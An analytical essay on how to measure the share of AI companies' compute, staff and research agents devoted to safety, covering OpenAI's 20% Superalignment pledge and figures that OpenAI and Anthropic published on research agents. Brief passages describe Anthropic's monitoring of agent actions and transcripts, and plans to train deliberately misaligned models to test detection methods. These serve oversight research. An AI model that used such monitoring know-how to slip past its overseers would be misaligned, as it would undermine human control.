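In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety", a broader description of the pledge than the original announcement had given. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise. Kwon also wrote that the company had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. Altman made the same claim in a post that NDTV reproduced, describing the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

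OpenAI's case is partly sound. The 2023 announcement called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" but added that many teams would contribute. Read literally, it promised compute to a problem, and the team was only the main group working on it. Leike was similarly imprecise that month in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), where he said that OpenAI was committing the compute "to this effort".

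But OpenAI pledged the 20% to aligning superintelligence, not to safety in general. It said in the same announcement that this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count towards the 20%, the pledge partly describes work the company was already doing rather than promising new resources. It might not even require much of that work to be about safety in a strict sense, since OpenAI listed training on human feedback, which also improves the product, among its current alignment techniques.

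The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise. OpenAI said that it did plan to keep it, so the company could answer without giving a number.

### Three readings of 20%

Even people who agree on which work the pledge covered can disagree about how much compute it promised. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth.

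Outside accounts of the pledge were no clearer. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in 2023 that it covered 20% of "today's secured computing power". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which suggests a share that grows with the company. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could mean either.

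The difference matters a great deal because AI companies' compute grows so fast. It would hardly matter if a company had the same amount every year. Suppose a company can supply 1 unit of compute in the first year, 3 in the second, 9 in the third and 27 in the fourth, for a total of 40. The table uses this invented growth rate to show what 20% could mean.

| Year | Company's compute | A fifth of each year's compute | A fifth of the first year's capacity, held for four years | A fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years |
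|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 27 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Total | 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of total | | 20% | 2% | 0.5% |

The most generous reading of the pledge provides forty times as much compute as the least generous. Under the middle reading, "compute" means chips, and the company reserves a fifth of the chips it has on the day of the pledge for the safety researchers for four years. Under the least generous reading, "compute" means a quantity of calculation that the researchers can use up.

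If capacity multiplies by $r$ each year, a fifth of the first year's capacity held for $n$ years makes up this share of the total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{0.2\,n\,(r-1)}{r^{n}-1}$$

If a fifth of the first year's compute is set aside every year for four years, it makes up 5.3% of the four-year total if capacity doubles annually, 2% if it triples and 0.9% if it quadruples. Spreading that fifth over the four years instead gives a quarter of the share, whatever the growth rate. With no growth, the shares would be 20% and 5%, and the second is the "5% a year" that Kahn's source mentioned.

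OpenAI grew faster than the invented company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s by the end of 2024 and 1.7 million by the end of 2025, so its capacity roughly quadrupled each year. A fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 would be 20,000 H100s, which would have been 5% of its capacity a year later and 1.2% a year after that.

Over four years, 20,000 H100s provide 80,000 chip-years of work, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. OpenAI could do that much work in about 17 days with all the chips it had at the end of 2025. The four years run until July 2027, so on this reading the company could still deliver all of it with one project near the end, long after it disbanded the team. That would satisfy the wording but not the original goal of solving the problem within those four years, because researchers can't do much with compute that arrives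 in the last few weeks.

The 20,000 figure is itself uncertain. OpenAI probably had fewer chips running in July 2023 than at the end of that year, which would make the promised amount smaller. However, "secured" might include chips the company had arranged to rent but were not yet running, which would make the promised amount larger.

None of this shows that OpenAI kept the pledge during the team's lifetime, unless one accepts the back-loaded reading. If the 1% to 2% figure refers to OpenAI's capacity at the time, and that capacity had already tripled since July 2023, the team would have had 3% to 6% of its July 2023 capacity, well short of a reserved fifth. That is close to the 5% a year promised under the smallest reading, but Kahn's sources, who saw the budgets or knew people who did, evidently didn't understand the promise that way.

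### How to count compute by purpose

A company can avoid most of these problems by measuring what its chips do. On large clusters of chips, the software that schedules jobs, such as training runs or batches of tests, normally records how many chips each job used and for how long. The company can then tag each job by its purpose, add up the chip-hours, adjust for the kind of chip, and separate research from serving customers.

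Tagging takes the most work. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label the jobs on a cluster and another to label the logs of internal chats and agents. Their categories follow the stages of AI development and include pre-training (where a model learns from a huge body of data), post-training (which shapes its behaviour), evaluation, experiments, internal use of finished models and service to customers. Safety and capabilities researchers both run evaluations and experiments, so each job needs a second tag for its purpose.

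The easiest source for the second tag is a project code that researchers enter when they submit a job. A company could check a random sample of jobs against the project's documents, because researchers have reasons to pick a convenient code. For example, they will label some borderline jobs as safety if the safety budget has room and the capabilities budget does not.

Next come the chip-hours. Ten chips that run for five hours supply 50 chip-hours, but an hour on an old chip achieves less than an hour on a new one. Epoch AI deals with this by converting every chip to H100-equivalents based on its maximum speed according to the specifications. Real performance can differ, since a chip may spend part of its time waiting for data, but the adjustment is much better than none. If job $j$ uses $h_j$ chip-hours on chips with a relative speed of $w_j$, and a fraction $s_j$ of the job is for safety,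 then

$$\text{safety share of compute} = \frac{\sum_j w_j h_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j h_j}$$

The next table applies this to an invented company that uses 100 million chip-hours a year. Its safety researchers work on old chips that are a third as fast as the new ones.

| Job | Million chip-hours | Relative speed | Adjusted chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Training the next model | 30 | 1 | 30 |
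| Capabilities experiments | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Safety experiments | 9 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 94 |

Before the adjustment, safety accounts for 9% of all chip-hours and 18% of research chip-hours. After it, the shares are 3.2% and 6.8%. A company that wanted to look good could report 18% without giving a false number. The detail about old hardware in the *New Yorker*'s account matters for the same reason. If its 1% to 2% is a share of chips rather than of computing power, the team had even less computing power than the figure suggests.

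A company may use the same chip to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night, so separating research from serving customers mostly means counting hours instead of chips. Some uses fit neither category, such as when legal staff ask the company's own model to summarise a contract. Agents that write research code belong under research, but they use enough compute to justify a separate line.

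Both pledges and counts depend on whether the total is all compute or only research compute. Epoch earlier estimated that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research. At a company with that split, 20% of all compute would equal a third of research compute. A count also needs a rule for which compute to include as the company's. Epoch's figures for OpenAI leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add about 25% to the total. Including them would lower safety's share of all compute but not its share of research compute.

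Even a careful count can mislead, because using less compute can be a sign of progress. If safety researchers at the invented company found a way to run the same experiments with half the chip-hours, and didn't use the savings to run more, their share of research compute would fall from 6.8% to 3.5%, although they would learn just as much.

### Jobs that serve both purposes

The table treats training the next model as pure capabilities work. This is a reasonable starting point because the company would have trained the model anyway. Safety researchers will probably study the finished model, but counting the training run as safety work for that reason would put safety's share of the company's research compute at 75%.

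Parts of the run are harder to classify. Suppose that 4 million of its 30 million chip-hours go on human feedback that makes the model both more helpful and less likely to give dangerous advice. Engineers estimate that leaving out the safety examples would save 1 million. The company could count these hours in any of four ways:

| Treatment of the 4 million shared chip-hours | Safety compute (millions) | Share of research compute |
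|---|---|---|
| Count none as safety | 3 | 6.8% |
| Count the additional cost of the safety examples | 4 | 9.1% |
| Count half | 5 | 11.4% |
| Count all | 7 | 15.9% |

The OECD applies the additional-cost rule to the experimental icebreaker, and it is probably the best of the four. It counts what the company spent because it cared about safety. But someone has to estimate the cost of a training run that never took place, and safety engineers may give a different answer from product engineers. An even split is easy to apply but has few other advantages. Whichever rule a company chooses, it should list the 4 million separately so that readers can apply a different one.

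The additional-cost rule works poorly when safety and capabilities need the same thing, such as OpenAI's planned automated alignment researcher. A model that can design alignment experiments, write the code and interpret the results could presumably do much the same for capabilities research. If the company wants the model for both purposes, dropping either one would save almost no compute, so the rule would attribute almost none to either. The training run is therefore best reported on its own line. The company can still divide the compute it later uses to run the model, because each copy works on one project or another.

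### What companies disclose

There is no known public figure for the compute that any frontier company used for safety in 2025 or 2026. Companies' total compute has become a little clearer. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and Epoch used these figures to estimate the company's chips. The capacity figures don't show how much compute went to research, let alone safety. Anthropic's IPO filing also treats compute as a single pool.

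Companies have become more secretive in other respects. Chan and colleagues note that many stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers. Outsiders can estimate broad categories of compute use from what companies spend, but they can't separate one experiment from another on the same cluster, as a count of safety compute would require. The closest thing to a public measurement is therefore the 1% to 2% figure for the Superalignment team, a single team that no longer exists.

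### How much compute safety work needs

A small share of compute is worrying only if safety researchers could do something useful with more, and some could not. The Alignment Project, the British fund to which OpenAI contributes, supports work in fields such as computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. Its projects may get access to compute as an optional extra. A mathematician trying to prove that one AI system can reliably check another's work mostly needs time. Policy staff who write release rules also need hardly any chips, and researchers who read a model's transcripts by hand need only a few.

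Experiments on existing models can also take fairly little compute. OpenAI said in 2023 that researchers could use the models of the day to study many of the problems of superintelligence. The Superalignment team did so in its December 2023 paper, which described experiments in getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. By Kahn's account, the team used far less compute than it had expected. A company could point to that paper as evidence that good alignment research doesn't require a fifth of its chips.

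The same team's plans show why others disagree. It wanted to train AI systems to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to judge alone, to run automated searches for bad behaviour, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods would detect them. Each test of the last kind requires a training run. Researchers can use a small model, but a method that detects a small misaligned model may miss a large one, so they also need to test a model closer in size to the company's best. At the invented company, training the next model takes 30 million adjusted chip-hours, and the safety researchers get 3 million a year. Even if they ran no other experiments, repeating that run once would use ten years of their compute.

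People who did the work say that such shortages were real. Leike wrote that it was "getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI's case for doing alignment research inside frontier companies also rests partly on the compute that some of it needs. None of these witnesses is neutral. Leike had just resigned in protest, and OpenAI, which has access to a great many chips, has an obvious interest in the view that important research requires them. But they agreed, despite their very different interests, that part of the field needs large amounts of compute.

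A refused request for compute is weaker evidence of neglect than it might seem, because AI companies ration compute for everyone. In Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman named the company's two top priorities as a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and said it would not have enough compute even for those. Capabilities researchers surely have requests refused often too. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment in advance. Scarcity explains the refusals but doesn't excuse them, because a reserved share is useful precisely when compute is scarce.

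Records of how much compute researchers requested would help to distinguish work that needs little compute from work held back by a lack of it. Suppose that two safety teams each use 2% of their company's research compute. One asked for 2% and got it. The other asked for 10%, and its managers cancelled three experiments when it got only 2%. Only the second team would benefit much from more chips. Requests are an imperfect guide, since some teams pad them and others stop asking after enough refusals, but they are still more informative than the share alone, especially with a list of the experiments that the team had to drop.

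The absolute amount matters too, because a small share of a very large company's compute can support a lot of research. At an assumed price of \$2 per chip-hour, running 20,000 H100s for a year would cost about \$350 million, or 70% of what philanthropists committed to AI safety in 2025. Those chips would have been only 1.2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If experiments stay the same size, a fixed set of chips remains just as useful however fast the rest of the company grows.

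A fixed supply of chips can complete fewer safety experiments at the scale of a frontier training run each year, because frontier runs keep using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that this compute grows by a factor of four to five a year. At a factor of four, chips that could complete sixteen such experiments in one year could complete four the next year and one the year after that.

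## Counting automated agents and inference budgets

A company can use its research chips to train models and run experiments, or for inference, which means running a finished model. When that model works as an agent on research tasks, inference becomes a form of research labour. The inference budget, meaning the compute, tokens or money that staff may use to run agents, matters as much as the hiring plan. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures for the agents that work on their research. The two sets are hard to compare, and only Anthropic's show how much of the work was for safety.

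### Five ways to count agents

Suppose a researcher asks an agent at nine in the morning to improve a training method. The agent starts four others, which each spend an hour writing and testing one version of the code while the first agent checks their results. The first agent then starts a trial run of the best version, waits six hours for it to finish and spends another hour writing up the outcome.

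This job had five agents at its peak and one for most of the day. The agents ran for 12 hours in total, but for half of that time the only agent running was waiting. They completed one task, or five if each version of the code counts separately. They also used tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and each token has a price.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
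|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | Copies running at a given moment | Idle copies, copies that other agents started, weak and strong models |
| Agent-hours | Total running time | Waiting, and differences in speed |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Repetition, failed attempts, and the strength of the model |
| Inference dollars | Tokens multiplied by their price | Price changes and profit margins |
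| Tasks completed | Jobs that agents finished | The size of the job, human help, and who judged the result |

Token counts can be especially misleading because better agents may need fewer tokens. A weak model that keeps retrying the same failed fix uses far more tokens than a strong one that finds the bug at once. Measuring spending partly corrects for this, since companies usually charge more per token for stronger models. But if the price of a model halves and staff use twice as much of it, spending stays the same while the amount of work doubles. A count of agents is therefore much more useful if it is reported with the models they run on, the prices of those models, and the share of time the agents spend waiting.

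### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher in its research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than \$600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than \$7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than \$150,000 and \$1.75 million respectively. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the API prices it charges outside customers, so they probably overstate what the agents cost the company.

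When use is this uneven, the median is a poor guide to the total budget. If the top 10% of researchers use at least \$7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least \$600, the average is at least \$940 a day even if everyone else uses nothing.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 agent-hours per researcher per working day. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the figure measures running time and not productivity, so it does not show that agents did the work of three extra researchers for each human one. A researcher who kept six agents running for four hours would come close to 25 agent-hours, whatever the agents achieved.

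OpenAI's count of researchers who run four or more agents at once uses each day's peak and includes subagents, the agents that other agents start. The researcher in the example above would therefore qualify after giving a single instruction. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

For completed tasks, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that its AI model Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and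 counted one as a success only if the agent needed no corrections. A long task that OpenAI counts as a success could therefore be a failure under Anthropic's definition.

OpenAI did not divide any of these figures between safety and capabilities. It did sort agents' tokens by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Both safety and capabilities research go through all six, so the list can't separate them. OpenAI found that agents' work had grown in every category since January, and that high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. (Few tokens need not mean little influence, since a decision to cancel an experiment fits in one sentence.)

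### Anthropic's agents and its automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic released its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, including lawyers and salespeople, which works out to nearly six agents per employee.

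If the 30,000 is an average over day and night, that is 90,000 agent-workdays every 24 hours, or 17 per employee. This is more than five times OpenAI's 3.1 per researcher, even though dividing by employees rather than researchers should lower Anthropic's ratio. Anthropic may use agents more heavily, but a gap this large could also come from differences in how the two companies count agents that are open and waiting.

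Anthropic's monitoring figures give a rough idea of how busy its agents are. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. Thirty thousand agents running all month would total 22 million agent-hours, so a billion decisions would be about 45 per agent-hour, or one every 80 seconds. Some of the agents may spend much of their time waiting, though a model can also take more than a minute on a single step.

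The most quoted number in the post is the 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". It comes from a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February. By August, Claude had also reached AL3 or higher for more than 90% of the work, but had not reached AL5 for any of it.

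According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was rating its own work, using records that Anthropic's staff and agents had written for other purposes. This may be the only practical way to rate so much work, and the ratings may be good. Anthropic could check them by having people on each team rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's answers, then publishing how often the two agreed.

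Even if every rating is correct, the index can rise very fast because it counts only the tasks that have passed a threshold. If a quarter of all tasks move from AL3 to AL4, the share that AI leads rises from 1% to 26%, but the average task rises by only a quarter of a level. At least 64% of the work was at AL3 in August, so another modest improvement could push the figure much higher. The 26% is also not a share of labour, since a researcher may spend a week on the one task that Claude can't lead and an hour supervising the five that it can.

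### How much of the agents' work is for safety

Anthropic also reports that in one week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni adds that Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities when it served safety and capabilities equally.

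The two percentages also limit how much of the compute AI-led research can have used. If it used a fraction $a$ of all research compute, and safety made up a share $x$ of the rest, then

$$0.12\,a + x\,(1-a) = 0.06$$

AI-led research can't have used more than half of the compute, because safety's share of the rest can't be negative. If AI-led research used a quarter, safety's share of the rest was 4%. Both results assume that the 12% refers to a part of the same total, and rounding makes the one-half limit slightly loose.

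To find out whether Anthropic's agents are more likely than its people to work on safety, one would need the safety share of its research staff in the same week. Compute figures can't show that Anthropic assigns agents to safety twice as often as people, because training the next model uses an enormous amount of compute and counts as capabilities. This lowers safety's share of total compute even if relatively few people work on the training run. Anthropic itself cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety.

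Monitoring also complicates counts of safety agents. Besides screening actions in advance, Anthropic uses a second system that reads agents' records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases a week go to people. This monitoring is safety operations rather than safety research, and it grows with the number of agents, whatever those agents do. If a company needs 5 monitoring agents for every 100 others, then growing from 1,000 other agents to 10,000 raises its monitors from 50 to 500. It can then announce a tenfold increase in safety agents without having added any to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a logging scheme that treats monitoring as its own type of workload, separate from research and from serving customers, and records the user, the model and the tokens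 for each entry. A company with such a log could count safety agents fairly easily, provided it also recorded which research was for safety.

### Converting agents into researchers

To compare agents with people, one has to decide how much of a researcher each agent is worth. If $P_S$ and $P_C$ are the people on safety and capabilities, $A_S$ and $A_C$ the agents, and $r_S$ and $r_C$ the fraction of a researcher's work that one agent does in the same time, then

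$$\text{safety share of labour} = \frac{P_S + r_S A_S}{P_S + P_C + r_S A_S + r_C A_C}$$

A hypothetical company has 50 safety researchers, 950 capabilities researchers and 10,000 agents, each equivalent to 0.05 of a researcher. The agents add the equivalent of 500 researchers. If 2% of the agents work on safety, they add the equivalent of 10 safety researchers, bringing the safety total to 60 out of 1,500. Safety then accounts for 4% of labour, although 5% of the human researchers work on it.

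Agents may also be less useful for safety than for capabilities. If an agent is worth 0.02 of a researcher on safety tasks but still 0.05 on capabilities tasks, the 200 safety agents add the equivalent of 4 researchers instead of 10, and the safety share falls to 3.6%. At this company, the difference in usefulness matters less than the number of agents that work on safety, but that would change if most of its safety labour came from agents.

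The value of 0.05 is made up, and real values are hard to find. One way to estimate them is to work out how long a person would have taken to do the same tasks. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic cites this as work that would not have happened otherwise. Four years of such work is worth less than four years of a researcher's normal work, so this method tends to overvalue agents.

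Another method starts from how much more researchers produce with agents than without. If each researcher runs $m$ agents and produces $u$ times as much as before, each agent is worth

$$r = \frac{u-1}{m}$$

The invented company has 10 agents per researcher, so counting each agent as 0.05 of a researcher means that agents raise output by half. If agents instead multiplied output by four, each would be worth 0.3 of a researcher. With 2% of agents on safety, the safety share of labour would then fall from 4% to 2.8%. The formula gives an average value per agent, and a researcher's tenth agent probably adds much less than the first.

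Company spending is a third clue to how much work agents do. At OpenAI, an average of at least \$940 a day for about 25 agent-hours works out to at least \$38 an hour. Anthropic's agents used about \$22 of compute an hour in an April 2026 experiment on a safety problem. If a researcher costs \$300 an hour, an agent at \$38 has to do 13% of a researcher's work to be worth the money, and one at \$22 about 7%. This reasoning assumes that companies know how much work they are getting for their money. OpenAI also pays less than API prices for its own models, and companies may run unprofitable agents now to learn how to use better ones later.

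### Asking staff how much faster they work

Most estimates of $u$ come from asking researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes extra work such as the 800 fixes.

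Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It also measures the amount of code the typical engineer adds to its codebase each day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Such polls warrant caution. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined an earlier, smaller one in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model could not automate research.

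METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so people who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as people who put it at 49%. Staff could tell from the survey's title and introduction what the result was for, and the key table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but it did not contact the people whose answers suggested low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

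The March poll avoids some of this because it has eight times as many respondents, and an estimate of output is more informative than a choice between likely and unlikely. But METR's more basic objection still applies. METR doubts that people can judge accurately how much AI changes their work, based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers. Chan and colleagues note that staff may overestimate the benefit while a tool is new, then underestimate it once they are used to it. Staff may also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

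For estimating the safety share, the March poll's biggest limitation is that it gives one median for everyone and no separate figure for safety teams. But if 5% of the 130 respondents worked on safety, a separate figure would cover only six or seven people, too few to show whether agents help them less than other staff. A company that wants to compare the two groups should probably survey all its safety researchers.

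In November 2026, METR, an outside group to which Anthropic had given access to internal data and staff, estimated that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This doesn't contradict the fourfold gain in the poll, because METR compared the whole company with itself a year before, when staff already used AI. More chips or more people could also account for some of the increase. But the estimate does show that one can't infer a company's speed from how productive its researchers feel. One reason may be that people had already become the bottleneck in reviewing code, as The Decoder reported in its account of Anthropic's June post. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI was speeding up its research but that it was "hard to say exactly how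 much". He also accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's report harder for others to check.

### Automation in the research budget

Money offers a way to look for automation without asking anyone how productive they are. Splitting the compute in the capital share into its parts makes the measure's weaknesses easier to see:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{T + I}{T + I + W} \times 100$$

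Here $T$ is the cost of training and experiments, $I$ the cost of inference for agents, and $W$ wages and other research costs. Replacing people with agents raises $I$ and lowers $W$, so the share goes up.

A high capital share alone is not evidence of automation. Anthropic's capital share was 74% in 2025, based on a partly assumed total of \$5.55 billion in research spending. Yet by Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. The capital spending went on compute of all kinds, long before agents did much research without close direction.

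Changes in the capital share can also mislead about how much automated labour has grown. Suppose a company spends \$300 million a year on training and experiments, \$20 million on agents and \$100 million on wages and everything else. If it then runs ten times as many agents at a fifth of the price per agent, its capital share rises only from 76% to 77%. If it instead keeps the same agents and doubles its spending on training and experiments, the share rises to 86%, even though automated labour hasn't increased.

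Chan and colleagues would break compute down by purpose and also compare the inference that a company's own staff use with the inference that serves customers, to distinguish automation from ordinary growth. A narrower ratio, agents' costs divided by the combined costs of agents and wages, can also help. In the example, it rises from 17% to 29% as the number of agents grows tenfold, and it doesn't change when the company spends more on training. A company could publish the ratio separately for safety and capabilities teams to show which was automating faster.

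### Directing agents to safety

Managers can reassign agents in a day, while hiring and training a safety researcher takes months or years. This makes agents attractive to people who want a larger share of effort to go to safety. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The proposal is to deliberately give safety a much larger share of the automated labour than it has of the staff.

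At the invented company, raising the share of agents working on safety from 2% to 20% would increase safety labour from 60 researcher-equivalents to 150. Capabilities labour would fall only from 1,440 to 1,350, or about 6%. The table shows safety's share of labour under different choices, with safety researchers at 5% of the staff throughout.

| Agents on safety | 10,000 agents, all worth 0.05 | 10,000 agents, worth 0.02 on safety | 100,000 agents, all worth 0.05 |
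|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.0% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 6.3% | 17.5% |

The more agents a company has, the less its staff list matters for measuring the safety share of its labour. With 100,000 agents, that share is already close to the share of agents that work on safety.

Companies may divide their agents between safety and capabilities in the same proportions as their researchers, even if nobody decides to. If each researcher gets an account and an inference budget, a company with 5% of its researchers on safety will have about 5% of its agents there too. Plans to catch up on safety by automating it would then leave safety's share of labour unchanged. If agents are also less useful on safety tasks, the same split lowers that share, as the middle row of the table shows. The invented company would have to put nearly 12% of its agents on safety to keep the share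 at 5%.

Safety's share of inference could be smaller than its share of the staff, because a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the inference in OpenAI's figures. If the average researcher at the invented company used \$940 of inference a day and the average safety researcher used \$600, safety would have 5% of the people but get 3.2% of the inference budget.

Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear rapid automation because it is unclear whether progress on alignment would speed up as much as progress on other abilities. OpenAI concedes that it "cannot assume" safety will keep pace. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could spend the time they save through automation on advancing capabilities rather than on oversight.

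Moving agents is also less effective without people to direct them. With 20% of the agents, each of the company's 50 safety researchers would supervise 40, compared with about eight for each capabilities researcher. OpenAI's experience with longer tasks suggests that agents still need frequent help, so many of the extra ones would probably sit idle or produce work that nobody had time to check. Each safety agent's value might well drop from 0.05 to 0.02, making the safety share 6.3% instead of 10%. That is still an improvement on 4%, but a company serious about the proposal would also have to move some of its researchers.

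An order to take agents off a project would also have to say where they should go, because compute that one project gives up tends to be used by others. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced type of model, over security concerns. In the following week the chips allocated to training and experiments with Astra fell by 59%. Allocations to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute remains valuable under new controls and will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses". An order to take 1,800 agents off one capabilities project would probably send most of them to another, unless it also assigned them to safety.

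## Combining people, compute and agents into one figure

Suppose the invented company with 50 safety researchers and 950 capabilities researchers gives the safety researchers 1% of its compute for experiments. Safety's share of the company's research effort is then 5% measured by people and 1% measured by compute, so the first estimate is five times as large as the second.

Which figure is more accurate depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute. Perhaps they can, by choosing their experiments more carefully. But if every project needs a set amount of compute per person, most of the 50 researchers are waiting for compute, and 1% is the better figure.

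### Three ways to combine two inputs

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs work together. This formula turns an amount of each input into a single amount. Applied to research, it combines people, compute and agents into one quantity, called the effective input.

The inputs first need comparable units. Count the company's researchers in tens and its compute in hundredths of the total, so that one unit of compute is what ten researchers would get if the company shared it out evenly. Safety has 5 units of people and 1 of compute, and capabilities has 95 and 99. With $L$ for people (labour) and $K$ for compute, there are three simple cases:

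$$E_{\text{sum}} = L + K \qquad E_{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{L \times K} \qquad E_{\text{min}} = \min(L, K)$$

The sum fits inputs that can fully replace each other, so a team with no compute could make up for it with more people. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, fits inputs that can partly replace each other. A team can manage with less compute, but each further cut reduces its output more, and with no compute it produces nothing. The minimum fits inputs that researchers need in fixed proportion, like drivers and lorries, where any surplus of one goes unused.

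| How the inputs combine | Safety | Capabilities | Safety share of effective input |
|---|---|---|---|
| They replace each other (sum) | 6 | 194 | 3.0% |
| They partly replace each other (geometric mean) | 2.2 | 97.0 | 2.3% |
| Fixed proportion (minimum) | 1 | 95 | 1.0% |

The equal weights and the ratio of one unit of compute to ten researchers are both invented. The results still measure inputs.

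The choice of units can change the safety share. Counting researchers individually instead of in tens gives people ten times the weight in the sum and raises the share from 3.0% to 4.6%. Counting them in hundreds lowers it to 1.4%. The geometric mean gives 2.3% in every case, because a change of units multiplies the safety and capabilities figures by the same factor. The minimum rises from 1% to 5% when researchers are counted in hundreds, because this assumes that one unit of compute is enough for a hundred people, so the 50 safety researchers would have more compute than they could use.

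If the same formula applies to safety and capabilities, and doubling every input doubles the effective input, the combined share must lie between the lowest and highest of the separate shares. At this company that range is 1% to 5%, and someone can report it without choosing a particular formula.

### Taking the weights from spending

Spending shares from a company's budget could replace the invented weights. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard economic result that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, the percentage gain from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of spending. A company that spends two thirds of its research budget on compute evidently expects 1% more compute to add about 0.67% to its research effort. If it has misjudged the mix, the weights will reflect its mistaken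 beliefs about how much each input adds.

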